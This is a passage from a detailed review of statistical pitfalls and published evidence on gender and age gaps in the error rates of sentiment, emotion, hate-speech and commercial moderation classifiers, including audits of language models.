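The formulas above assume that the texts are independent. When they are not, the estimated gap may stay the same, but the interval is too narrow, so a chance difference can look real.

Treating repeated runs of a model as additional people makes the interval too narrow. Language models can answer differently each time, so researchers often run them several times. Ten runs on the same 200 sad posts produce 2,000 answers, and entering them all into the formula gives an interval of 6 to 14 points instead of −2 to 22. The extra runs show how consistent the model is but add no information about how it would treat other men and women. The researcher should average the runs for each post first, then calculate the interval from the posts.

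Many texts by the same author cause a similar problem. The Polish data of Huang and colleagues contain 10,919 tweets by only 86 people, an average of 127 each. If the classifier misclassifies one person's sarcasm, it may get dozens of that person's tweets wrong. A standard correction divides the number of texts by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of texts per author and ρ is the correlation between errors on texts by the same author. Even if ρ is only 0.05, the divisor is 7.3, and the Polish tweets carry as much information as about 1,500 tweets by different people. A simple remedy is to estimate the interval by randomly sampling authors instead of tweets.

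### Many groups and many tests

A single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a gap where none exists. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. A researcher who compares several age bands on several classifiers can easily run 20 tests.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, tested 16 detectors for four attributes of student writers, including gender, so they divided their level of 0.01 by 64. The correction lowers the power of each test. At the corrected level, detecting the 10-point gap in sad posts would take about 790 positives per group instead of 290. If a corrected test finds no significant gap for a small group, that is therefore weak evidence that there is no gap. Stowe and colleagues make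 this point about American Indian and Alaska Native students, who wrote 208 of the essays and for whom no detector showed a significant difference.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that common summaries of the differences between groups are too high on average, because random variation in each group's measured rate adds to them. Suppose a classifier misses exactly 25% of positive texts in each of ten age bands, and a researcher samples 100 positives from each band. The highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 13 points on average, though the true difference is zero.

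Sampling noise inflates the variance between groups by the average of the squared standard errors, so this amount can be subtracted. Researchers usually obtain an interval with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new random samples from the data. This adds the same noise a second time, so Lum and colleagues subtract the amount twice. On a well-known income dataset, the uncorrected summaries indicated significant differences between groups, but the corrected one did not.

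Even with only two groups, taking the absolute value of the gap inflates it on average. If each group has 100 positives and the same true error rate of 25%, the average absolute gap is about 5 points. The equality differences in Huang and colleagues' study have this problem and are reported without confidence intervals. The study's Portuguese test set had about 57 hateful tweets. If a classifier missed 40% of them regardless of gender, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 10 points between men and women. The four gender gaps reported for this set range from 2 to 10 points, so they provide no real evidence of a difference.

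### Separating gender and age from other differences

A gap between men and women can be real and still be caused by something other than gender. Suppose a classifier errs on 30% of short posts and 10% of long ones, whoever wrote them. If 80% of men's posts are short and only 20% of women's are, the classifier's error rate is 26% for men and 14% for women, a 12-point gap caused entirely by post length. Template tests have the same problem, because first names that indicate a gender also suggest an age.

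A researcher could compare short posts only with short posts. Doing this for length, topic and language background at once would leave very few texts in each comparison. Regression handles them together. Dayanik, Vu and Padó (2022), in *Bias Identification and Attribution in NLP Models With Regression and Effect Sizes*, describe a procedure that Stowe and colleagues later used for detectors. When the outcome is right or wrong, the method is logistic regression:

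- log-odds of an error = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × gender + *b*₂ × length + *b*₃ × second-language writer + …

The odds are the chance of an error divided by the chance of a correct answer. The computer finds the coefficients that best fit the observed errors, and *b*₁ is the difference between men and women whose texts are alike in the other listed respects. In the example of short and long posts, *b*₁ would be zero, but men would still receive almost twice as many wrong answers. A study should report both the regression, which helps to explain the gap, and the unadjusted error rates, which show who is affected.

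The method requires length, topic and the other factors to be recorded for every text, and an unrecorded factor can still account for the gender coefficient. The predictors also must not be near-copies of one another, because the regression cannot separate the effects of predictors that are. Dayanik and colleagues check this with the variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of one predictor's variation that the others explain. They treat a value of 4 or more, which corresponds to an *R*² of at least 0.75, as severe overlap.

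The basic formula also assumes that gender has the same effect in every kind of text. Dayanik and colleagues examined programs that match pronouns to names. For one 2017 program, the score for women was 0.80 times the score for men when neither candidate name was in the pronoun's sentence, but 1.10 times when only the wrong name was. Each subset had only about 300 examples, so part of this difference may be due to chance. Researchers can add a term that lets the gender effect vary by kind of text if they have enough texts to estimate it.

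### Significant gaps that explain little

With enough texts, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. For example, with 20,000 positives per group, error rates of 21% and 20% differ significantly. Dayanik and colleagues therefore recommend adding dominance analysis, which fits the regression with every combination of the other predictors, once with gender and once without, and averages how much gender improves the fit. This average estimates how much of the variation in errors gender explains.

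The oldest of the six pronoun programs, from 2013, scored 55.4 out of 100 on passages about men and 45.5 on passages about women, even though gender explained little of the variation in its results. The gender coefficient was significant at the 0.001 level, but its dominance score was only 0.008, and all nine predictors together explained about 5% of the variation.

A gap in error rates usually explains little of the variation when each prediction is scored as right or wrong. For two groups of equal size, the share of variation that a gap *d* explains is (*d* / 2)² / (*e* × (1 − *e*)), where *e* is the overall error rate. The gap between 30% and 20% explains 0.05² / (0.25 × 0.75), or 1.3%. Knowing the author's gender does little to predict whether the classifier will miss a particular post, but the classifier misses ten more of every hundred sad posts by men than by women.

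Cut-offs for "negligible" effects can therefore mislead. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) counts a statistically significant gender effect as unbiased if it explains less than 1% of the variation. That rule was designed for language models' ratings of human traits. It would classify any gap below 8.7 percentage points as unbiased if applied to a classifier that errs on a quarter of texts.

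Stowe and colleagues use another scale, on which the importance of all predictors adds up to 100%, and they treat anything above 5% as meaningful. The nine dominance scores for the 2013 pronoun program add up to 0.037. Gender's score of 0.008 is below the cut-off on the previous scale, but it is 22% of that total, far above the 5% cut-off.

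## Sentiment and emotion classifiers

Sentiment classifiers sort texts into positive, negative and sometimes neutral, and emotion classifiers name a feeling such as anger or joy. Companies use them to summarise customer reviews, and researchers use them to follow the public mood. Studies have found more errors on texts written by men than on texts written by women, but differences in both directions when the sentences are about men and women. Hardly any studies have measured error rates for older writers.

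### A test of two opposite predictions

The TalkLife study by Smirnov and colleagues is by far the largest on author gender. Before the analysis, they registered two hypotheses. The first was that classifiers make more errors on women's posts, because training data often contain fewer women and annotators may hold stereotypes about how women write. The second was that classifiers make more errors on men's posts, because women on average express emotions more openly and men report more difficulty describing their feelings.

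TalkLife offers 64 mood tags. Smirnov and colleagues used 16 of them and grouped them into five emotions (sadness, anger, fear, affection and happiness), then into negative and positive. After removing very short and very long posts, they had 1,711,514 posts by 146,883 users, each post labelled with its author's self-reported gender and mood.

The registered analysis covered nine classifiers, three of them word lists and six fine-tuned models. Smirnov and colleagues converted every answer to positive, negative or neutral, so a classifier that labelled an angry post "sad" made no error. They then counted two kinds of mistake. A valence error puts a post on the wrong side, positive instead of negative or the reverse. A salience error misses the emotion altogether, because the classifier answers "neutral". Their worked example implies these definitions:

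- valence error = wrong side / (wrong side + correct)
- salience error = neutral / (neutral + correct)
- total error = (wrong side + neutral) / all posts

The valence and salience error rates do not add up to the total error rate. If a classifier labels a third of the negative posts as negative, a third as positive and a third as neutral, its valence and salience errors are both 50% and its total error is 67%.

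### More errors on men's posts

The valence errors support the second hypothesis at every level of detail.

| Level | Comparisons | Significantly higher for men | Significantly higher for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (2 per classifier) | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Emotion (5 per classifier) | 45 | 43 | 0 |
| Mood tag (16 per classifier) | 144 | 115 | 0 |

The same posts appear at all three levels, so the 207 confirmations are not independent. In the first row, all nine classifiers mistook negative posts for positive ones, and positive posts for negative ones, more often when the writer was a man. A simple lean towards one label cannot explain this result, because a classifier that leaned towards "negative" for men, for example, would have made fewer errors on their negative posts.

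Salience errors were mostly higher for men too. The NRC word list seemed to miss negative emotion more often in women's posts, but the difference was not significant at the registered threshold.

Every post in the study carried an emotional tag, so Smirnov and colleagues could not measure how often classifiers detect emotion where there is none. A classifier that is more likely to label women's writing as emotional, whether or not it is, would make fewer salience errors on women's posts and more false positives on their neutral ones, but the study would show only the drop in salience errors.

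Nine language models, all given the same instruction without examples, also made more errors of both kinds on men's posts. Smirnov and colleagues had not preregistered this analysis and treat it as exploratory. To protect users' privacy, they ran the models on their own computers, which limited them to fairly small ones such as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 30 billion. It is not yet known whether large commercial models have the same gap, or how big it is.

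The data are also limited to English posts from 2011 to 2019, and too few came from users outside the categories "male" and "female" to analyze separately. A mood tag records how the author felt, which may not be evident in the post. The comparisons do not adjust for the length or topic of posts, so they show which group's posts are misclassified more often, but not whether gender is the reason.

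The significance test treats posts as independent, although the average user wrote almost 12. If errors on the same user's posts have a correlation of 0.05, the correction described earlier divides the number of posts by about 1.5. With nearly 147,000 users, the overall gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of the 115 mood-tag results might no longer be significant.

### False differences between samples

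Researchers often compare how common an emotion is in two sets of posts. A gap in error rates can produce a difference between the sets even if people feel the same. Suppose that a share *f* of posts by each gender are sad, that the classifier misses a share *e* of women's sad posts, and that it misses an extra share *d* of men's:

- share of women's posts labelled sad = *f* × (1 − *e*)
- share of men's posts labelled sad = *f* × (1 − *e* − *d*)
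- false relative difference = (1 − *e*) / (1 − *e* − *d*) − 1

With *e* = 0.40 and *d* = 0.05, the result is 0.60 / 0.55 − 1, or about 9%. A researcher would report that sadness is 9% more common in women's posts than in men's, although it is equally common in both.

Smirnov and colleagues calculated this figure for every combination of classifier and mood tag, using total error. It exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations and reached about 50% in the worst case. Averaged over all classifiers, it was highest for posts tagged "excited" (24%), "furious" (17%) and "lonely" (16%), and lowest for "angry" (5%), "frustrated" (4%) and "annoyed" (4%). "Furious" and "angry" both belong to the anger category, so a single result for that category can hide the threefold difference between them.

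For comparison, they cite changes that earlier research measured on social media after news events. Anxiety rose by 20% in Spain after the election of a prime minister, sadness by 40% in the United States after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died, and anger by 80% in Germany after the Hanau shootings. The comparison makes the problem look larger than it usually is, because the formula assumes that women wrote all of one sample and men wrote all of the other. If the share of women rises from 50% to 60%, the classifier in the example detects 58% of sad posts instead of 57.5%, a false increase of only 0.9%. The full 9% applies when a researcher compares men with women directly.

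The formula also leaves out false positives. If 20% of each gender's posts are sad and the classifier wrongly labels 10% of the rest as sad, it labels 20% of women's posts and 19% of men's as sad. The false difference then shrinks from 9% to 5%.

### Human readers and men's emotions

Classifiers might make more errors on men's posts because the people who label training data do. To check whether human readers also make more errors on men's writing, Smirnov and colleagues used enISEAR, the collection of event descriptions in which annotators guess a missing emotion word. *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English* (Troiano, Padó and Klinger, 2019) reports that crowdworkers in the United Kingdom and Ireland wrote the 1,001 descriptions, 143 for each of seven emotions. Men wrote 423 and women 578.

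The annotators chose the wrong emotion for 27.8% of the labels on men's texts and 23.6% on women's. The reported p-value is 0.001, but the test treats all 5,005 labels, five for each text, as independent. Annotators who read the same text tend to be right or wrong together. All five chose the writer's emotion for 499 texts, and none did for 74. If the labels were independent and had the same overall accuracy, those counts would be about 232 and 1. The counts that Troiano and colleagues published imply a correlation of about 0.45 between labels on the same text, so the 5,005 labels carry about as much information as 1,800 independent ones. Correcting for this raises the p-value to between 0.04 and 0.05.

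Smirnov and colleagues also ran a test that avoids the problem by giving each sentence a single label, the majority choice. The error rates were 23.4% for men and 18.2% for women (p = 0.047), and the 95% interval for the gap is roughly 0 to 10 percentage points. This is moderate evidence that readers misjudge men's emotions more often than women's, and it is much weaker than the first p-value suggests.

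The mix of emotions does not explain the gap. Some emotions are far harder to recognise than others (annotators were right on 99% of the labels for joy and 47% of those for shame), but men and women described the seven emotions in similar proportions. If annotators had been equally accurate for both genders within each emotion, the overall error rates would have been 24.9% for men and 25.7% for women.

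However, annotators of enISEAR made a different kind of mistake from the one counted on TalkLife. In about two fifths of their errors, they mistook shame for guilt, guilt for shame or disgust for anger. None of these would count as an error on TalkLife, because both emotions in each pair are negative. So the enISEAR result supports the explanation from human labelling only indirectly.

### Reviews by men and women

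*Gender bias in sentiment analysis* (Thelwall, 2018) provided the first evidence that the error rates of sentiment classifiers differ by the writer's gender. Thelwall tested a word-list program on UK residents' TripAdvisor reviews of hotels and restaurants and found men's opinions harder to detect because men stated them less explicitly. Separate versions of the word list for men and women did not solve the problem.

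In a companion study, *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis*, Thelwall (2018) tested whether trained classifiers have the same gap. The classifiers were trained to predict the rating that a reviewer had given on a five-step scale, so the reference label came from the person who wrote the text, as on TalkLife. Each set of reviews contained equal numbers at every rating and at most one review per person, so a difference could not come from women giving higher ratings or from a few prolific reviewers.

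For three-star hotels, a classifier trained on 4,000 reviews by both genders produced ratings that correlated at about 0.78 with the ratings women gave and 0.76 with those men gave, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The difference is small, but it recurred for four-star hotels, all hotels together and restaurants, at almost every training set size.

Training on men's reviews did not reverse the gap. At the same training size for three-star hotels, correlations were at least 0.775 for women's reviews and at most 0.76 for men's, whichever gender had written the training texts. Training on one gender often helped a little with that gender's reviews, but doubling the number of training reviews always helped more. A shortage of men's writing in the training data therefore does not explain the gap.

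Thelwall had to infer gender from first names, and kept only names for which at least 90% of bearers in the US census were of one gender. Random mistakes in inferring gender would make the gap look smaller. The method also discarded about 70% of reviewers and, as Thelwall notes, may over-represent older people if younger people use pseudonyms more often.

### Sentences about men and women

The studies so far compare texts written by different groups of people. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, instead varied the person described in the text, using pairs such as "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated". They built the 8,640 sentences of their Equity Evaluation Corpus from 11 templates and gave them to the entrants in a competition, who did not know what the sentences were for. Fifty teams submitted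 219 sets of results, each scoring the sentences from 0 to 1 for the strength of one emotion or for how positive they were.

| Score for | No significant difference | Higher for sentences about women | Higher for sentences about men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 12 | 21 | 13 |
| Fear | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Joy | 12 | 25 | 8 |
| Sadness | 12 | 18 | 16 |
| Positive sentiment | 5 | 22 | 9 |

About three quarters of the submissions consistently gave one gender higher scores, but which gender depended on the emotion. More systems scored women higher on joy and men higher on fear, while they split almost evenly on sadness. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also found that most submissions without a significant gender difference had performed poorly on real tweets.

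The differences were small, averaging no more than 0.03 in the submissions where they were significant, though the largest difference for a single pair was 0.34. A shift of 0.03 changes a yes-or-no answer only if the score was already within 0.03 of the threshold. The sentences had no reference scores, so the results show that systems scored the two versions differently, but not which score was wrong.

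Another weakness of fixed templates is that small rewordings can change the measured bias considerably even when the meaning stays the same, according to earlier work cited in *BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025). *BTC-SAM* uses language models to write more varied sentence pairs for whatever groups the user names. The models' first drafts were 78% to 93% positive, so the researchers had to instruct them to add negative versions. The paraphrased sentences revealed differences that the original ones had missed.

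Newer language models also give mixed results on descriptions of men and women. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on inferring people's emotions from captions. The person's gender was significantly associated with at least one emotion in the answers of GPT-4o mini, Mistral and LLaMA, but not in those of GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLLaMA. All except TinyLLaMA tended to name fewer emotions for men. Changing the instructions did not remove the gender patterns, but fine-tuning reduced them somewhat.

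### Words for old and young

In the main study of age, *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2018), Díaz, Johnson and colleagues collected 121 sentences containing "old", "older" or "oldest" from a blog community of older adults and replaced the word with "young", "younger" or "youngest". They ran both versions through 15 sentiment tools and reported that the "young" sentences were 66% more likely to receive a positive score.

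The 66% figure compares positive answers with neutral ones, so it is not the increase in the share of positive answers. Strictly speaking, it also applies only to word lists that their makers had not validated on social media, because the regression lets the effect vary by type of tool. For those word lists, the published coefficients imply that the share of positive answers rose from about 31% to 44%. For trained classifiers validated on social media, the coefficients imply almost no effect on positive answers relative to neutral ones (a factor of 0.98). When the tools were tested individually, only 4 of the 15 were significantly more likely to score the "young" version as positive.

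Nobody labelled the sentences, so a changed score is not always an error. For example, one of the originals was "Old age is worth waiting for", and replacing "old" with "young" changes its meaning.

Díaz and colleagues also tested adjectives that do not mention age. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words it appears near, to find "older" and "younger" relatives of 500 common adjectives. For "stubborn", one embedding gave "obstinate" as the older relative and "courageous" as the younger one. Sentences with "younger" adjectives were more likely to receive positive scores. But "courageous" is more positive than "obstinate", so in such cases the sentiment tool is right to score it higher, and the stereotype comes from the embedding, which links these words to age.

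Finally, they retrained one classifier, Sentiment140, to find the source of its bias toward "young". It was originally trained on over a million tweets, labelled automatically by their emoticons. When it was trained on all the tweets, replacing "old" with "young" raised the share of sentences classified as positive by 13.6 percentage points, a net change in 23 of 169 sentences. When they retrained it without the 13,781 tweets that mentioned "old" or "young", the replacement changed the classification of only two sentences. The bias therefore came almost entirely from about 1% of the training data.

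All of this concerns sentences that mention age. Whether sentiment classifiers make more errors on text written by older people is a separate question, and much of the literature on it is conjecture. *Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, suggests that a classifier might rate an older reviewer's "The movie was good" as less positive than a younger reviewer's more exuberant praise, but it offers this as a hypothetical example, without a measurement.

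Recent work on language models and age has mostly examined tasks other than sentiment or emotion classification. *LLMs Do Not See Age* (2025) tests summaries of medical research, and *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026) examines stereotypes in stories that language models wrote. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer, because it tests how a model identifies emotions while playing people of various ages from 5 to 70. The model's answers reflect its portrayal of each age, so they don't measure how often it misidentifies the emotions of real people that age.

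Two studies of real people offer indirect evidence. *Speaking Well and Feeling Good* compared the language in which older and young adults expressed their passing thoughts. The older adults reported more positive feelings but did not use a significantly higher share of positive words (a median of 21.6%, compared with 19.7% for the young adults). A word count could therefore miss a real difference in mood between age groups, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference in word use. *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* compared the personality scores that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred from users' posts with the users' questionnaire answers. The differences in error between younger and older users were inconsistent between the two models.

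## Hate speech and toxicity classifiers

Hate speech classifiers detect attacks on people because of a characteristic such as sex, race or religion, while toxicity classifiers detect rude comments of any kind. Most research on their errors compares the groups that comments describe. The main study to compare the people who wrote the text found large gaps in false positives by age, but did not report which age group had more. The clearest recent finding on comments about women is that some language models miss hateful statements about them more often. Nobody seems to have measured error rates for abuse aimed at older people.

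### Tweets by men and women, younger and older

Huang and colleagues trained four classifiers in each of their five languages. Logistic regression weighs single words and short phrases, two neural networks (one convolutional, one recurrent) process words in sequence, and the fourth classifier was BERT. The English collection is by far the largest, with 83,077 tweets by 64,067 people. Its gaps, in percentage points, were:

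| Classifier | AUC | False positives, by age | False negatives, by age | False positives, by gender | False negatives, by gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | 10.4 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| Convolutional network | 0.93 | 8.3 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Recurrent network | 0.94 | 11.8 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| BERT | 0.58 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The English test set had about 12,500 tweets, of which about 7,900 were harmless. With that many harmless tweets, chance would rarely change a false positive gap by more than 2 points. The first three classifiers had false positive gaps of 8 to 12 points by age and about 6 points by gender, which are too large to be due to chance. Their false negative gaps by age are probably real too, but chance could explain the ones by gender.

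The age gap is also large compared with the classifiers' overall error rates. The recurrent network misclassified 10.2% of the tweets. Even if all its mistakes had been false positives, it would have wrongly flagged only 16% of the harmless tweets. For two groups of similar size, a 16% average and a gap of 11.8 points mean rates of about 22% and 10%, and a lower average would make the ratio higher. So the network wrongly flagged one age group's harmless tweets at least twice as often as the other's.

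The published figures are absolute values, so they do not show which group that was. The ten words most typical of men's tweets included "idiot", "idiots" and a swear word, while those most typical of women's included "adorable" and "yoga". A classifier sensitive to insults and swearing would therefore probably flag more of men's harmless tweets, but the study does not give the rates that would confirm this. It lists no typical words for age groups.

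Wrong age labels probably make the age gap look too small. The correction described earlier, using Face++'s accuracy for age in English, raises the measured gaps from 8 to 12 points to about 12 to 16. Because that accuracy is uncertain, the largest gap could be from 14 to 25 points. For gender, the correction raises the gap only from about 5.5 points to 6.3. However, if Face++'s mistakes are related to the classifier's, the true age gap could be smaller than the measured one.

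The English data also merge several collections with different labelling rules. If younger and older users are unevenly spread across them, part of the age gap may come from differences between the collections. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) note in *Lost in Moderation* that in one of these collections, a single user wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and a single user wrote 90% of the racist ones. If the same is true of the merged data, the false negative gaps would depend heavily on a few people. The false positive gaps would be less affected, because they are measured on harmless tweets.

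BERT's gaps are small because it failed at the task, not because it is fair. Huang and colleagues suggest that it did badly because it was trained on long Wikipedia articles, whereas the tweets averaged about 20 words.

Among the other languages, the evidence of a gap is strongest for Italian. The false positive rates of the three classifiers that worked differed by 19 to 21 points between age groups, well above the 7 or so points that chance could produce in a test set of about 850 tweets. However, these classifiers were much less accurate than the English ones, with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.76.

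The Polish data produced the largest gaps in the study, but they rest on a test set with only about 146 hateful tweets, written by at most 86 people. The false negative gaps by age and gender were 25.6 and 26.6 points for logistic regression, 38.9 and 41.1 for the convolutional network, and 33.5 and 34.0 for the recurrent one. If a few prolific accounts wrote most of the hateful tweets, these gaps reflect differences between those accounts and are weak evidence about men and women in general. The similarity between the age and gender gaps supports this explanation, because it would occur if much the same accounts made up one gender and one age group. Huang and colleagues also split the tweets at random, so most authors in the test set probably appeared in the training set too, and the classifiers may have learned the habits of individual accounts.

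No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this comparison with current models, so the best available figures for authors come from classifiers that few people would choose today.

### Commercial moderation services

Website owners often buy moderation as a service. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) tested four such services: OpenAI's Moderation API, Perspective, Google Cloud's text moderation and Clarifai. They used comments that Jigsaw had published with labels for toxicity and the groups mentioned. For gender, they compared comments about men with comments about all other genders combined.

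OpenAI's service flagged the two sets at rates that differed by 7.4 percentage points. This is a demographic parity gap, which does not measure error. Achara and Chhabra also compared only the comments that were negative about a group, which makes the two sets more alike, but this comparison still counts all flags, whether right or wrong. They also do not report whether the service flagged comments about men more or less often.

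Their summary refers to content "belonging to users from minority groups", but the labels describe the people mentioned in a comment. A reader could easily mistake the result for a finding about posts written by women.

By the parity measure, Google's service was the fairest of the four, with gaps close to those of a baseline that labelled comments at random. But when Hartmann and colleagues tested it in 2024 on Civil Comments, the collection from which the Jigsaw data come, it wrongly flagged 58.4% of harmless comments. Its gaps may therefore be small only because it flags comments so indiscriminately.

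Fairness also depends on the classification threshold. When Achara and Chhabra raised it from 0.5 to 0.7, Perspective became fairer by their measures and Google's service became less fair.

Hartmann and colleagues also tested Amazon's and Microsoft's services, and compared comments about eight groups, including women but not men. They used the pinned AUC, which is the AUC calculated on comments about one group mixed with an equal number of random comments. Their figures only partly support their conclusion that comments about women consistently received the most accurate moderation. Averaged over the five services, the pinned AUC for women was the highest of eight groups on ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-generated statements. It was second of six on HateXplain, which consists of short posts by people, and third of eight on Civil Comments. On ToxiGen, OpenAI's service had its lowest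 pinned AUC for women, at 82%.

The type of text affected error rates more than the group it was about. Perspective missed 21% of the toxic comments in Civil Comments, where the abuse is mostly explicit, but 75% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, which mostly avoid slurs and insults. If abusive comments about one group contain more open insults than those about another, a service will catch a larger share of the abuse against the first group, even if the group mentioned doesn't affect its decisions. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison assumes comments about each group are equally difficult to classify.

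### The same sentence about different groups

Wang and Song removed this difference by comparing identical sentences. Their templates come from HateCheck, a test suite from 2021, and name women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. In September 2026 they gave the sentences to four language models from Chinese developers and asked each for a label, a confidence score and a brief reason. For every group they calculated an excess error rate:

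- excess error for women = error rate on statements about women − average error rate on the same statements about the other six groups

The table shows the results for women, in percentage points with 95% intervals. The first column follows from the published counts.

| Model | Hateful statements about women missed, of 325 | Excess false negatives | Excess false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 30 | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | −0.3 (−0.9 to 0.0) |
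| DeepSeek Flash | 16 | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 6 | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −1.2 (−2.3 to −0.3) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 2 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | 1.4 (−0.5 to 4.2) |

Hy4 missed about 9% of the hateful statements about women and, on average, less than 1% of those about the other groups. The results for Hy4 and DeepSeek remain statistically significant after correcting for testing seven groups on four models, but GLM's result does not. The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because HateCheck includes misspelled copies of some sentences and Hy4 tended to make the same mistake on both versions. According to Wang and Song, earlier tests of fine-tuned BERT classifiers and of GPT-3.5 also found more errors on abuse of women.

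Early work on toxicity classifiers found that merely mentioning certain groups could cause false positives, and GLM seems to have the same problem on the full HateCheck suite. It wrongly flagged 13 harmless statements about Black people, or 10.4%, compared with at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of those 13 mistakes were on slurs that Black speakers had reclaimed, and HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs only for some groups. In matched sentences, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. None of the four models had a clear excess of false positives for women, but with only 96 harmless templates, the test could have missed a gap of a few points.

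The models' stated reasons suggest why they missed abuse of women. In its reasons, Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. Wang and Song found such contrasts in the reasons for 22 of Hy4's 30 missed templates and 9 of DeepSeek's 16. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, so this evidence about the cause is only suggestive.

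It also raises a doubt about the reference labels. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the group. A threat to murder "that woman" may be a threat against one individual, yet HateCheck labels it hateful, so some of the models' counted errors may be reasonable readings. This doubt does not apply to "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also missed. Replacing "women" with "men" would have helped separate the two explanations, but HateCheck has no sentences about men.

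Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the instruction. The definition names sex as a protected characteristic. The excess fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 points for DeepSeek. They conclude that the definition did not help, but the data are also compatible with an improvement of about 4 points in each model. A definition can make a model worse at protecting a group it leaves out. Hy4's excess for immigrants, whom HateCheck's definition does not mention, rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

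These results are compatible with those of Hartmann and colleagues, because a service can rank comments about women well in a collection where much of the abuse is explicit, while a different model misses milder statements in matched sentences.

### Other audits of language models

An audit needs to report both false positive and false negative rates, because a model's tendency to flag too much or too little text as abusive can hide a gap between groups in one of them. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which Flan-T5 and OPT-IML flagged abuse too rarely, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 flagged it too often. A model that labels nearly everything abusive misses little abuse aimed at any group, so its false negative rates will be similar across groups even if its false positive rates are not.

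No audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to report both error rates for hateful comments about women and about men. Wang and Song come closest, reporting both rates for women but not comparing them with rates for men. Other audits, on related tasks, change the gender in a text and record how the model's answer changes.

*Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, a 2026 study, varied the genders of the victim and the perpetrator in the same posts. Llama 4 classified 30% to 40% of the posts as describing partner violence, depending on the combination of genders, and Gemini 3 classified 31% to 36% that way. These percentages show that gender affected the models' answers, but they don't show which answers were wrong.

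*Unequal Verdicts* (2026) tested six models on fake news and changed the gender of the person making each statement. The verdict changed for 9.8% of statements with the most stable model, Qwen-3 14B, and for 35.1% with the least stable, Llama-3.2 3B. A statement is either true or false, so every change means the model was wrong about at least one version. These rates do not show whether the models made more mistakes about statements by women or by men.

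*When to Invoke* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that compares a model's toxicity scores for versions of a sentence that name different groups. If the scores vary too much, a second prompt instructs the model to give all versions scores no more than 0.02 apart. Ren and colleagues judge fairness by how little the scores vary, so a model that follows the instruction will look fair even if it scores every version of a hateful sentence below the toxicity threshold and misses the hate against all groups equally.

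### Young people's slang and sense of harm

Teenagers' slang poses a problem for moderation because its meaning can change before the training data are updated. Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha’s Digital Language*, collected 100 expressions used by children born from 2010 onwards, such as "let him cook", which can encourage a player or mock one. They asked four language models, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and 24 children aged 11 to 14 what the expressions meant and how they might cause harm.

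| Group or model | Understood the basic meaning | Recognised the possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 11 to 14 | 98.0% | 92.0% |
| Parents | 68.0% | 35.0% |
| Moderators | 72.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude | 68.1% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4 | 64.2% | 38.4% |
| Gemini | 62.4% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3 | 58.3% | 32.5% |

The models did about as well as the adults, and both groups did far worse than the children. The test partly favoured the children, since children of the same age had helped to establish the correct interpretations. More importantly, the study included no adult slang for comparison, so it does not show an error gap by age. The models also explained isolated expressions instead of classifying real messages. A model that fails to explain how "let him cook" can be an insult might still recognise the mockery from the rest of a conversation.

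Young people may also consider different things harmful than adults do. For *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 66 people in China aged 13 to 21, who submitted messages they had received and judged texts from public datasets. The researchers collected 5,092 texts that the young people considered toxic and adults did not. For the submitted messages, the adults were three of the researchers.

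Perspective labelled 44% of the test texts correctly, compared with 57% to 61% for the fine-tuned models and 50% to 64% for language models given a simple instruction. The published rates for the fine-tuned models imply that about 57% of their test texts were toxic, so flagging every text would have been about as accurate as the weakest of them. GPT-4o often missed short, sarcastic remarks such as "Actually, everyone knows whether you've worked hard or not". Its accuracy rose from 61% to about 68% when the instruction included the young person's age and gender and details such as who had sent the message. Fine-tuning raised GLM-4's accuracy from 64% to 73%.

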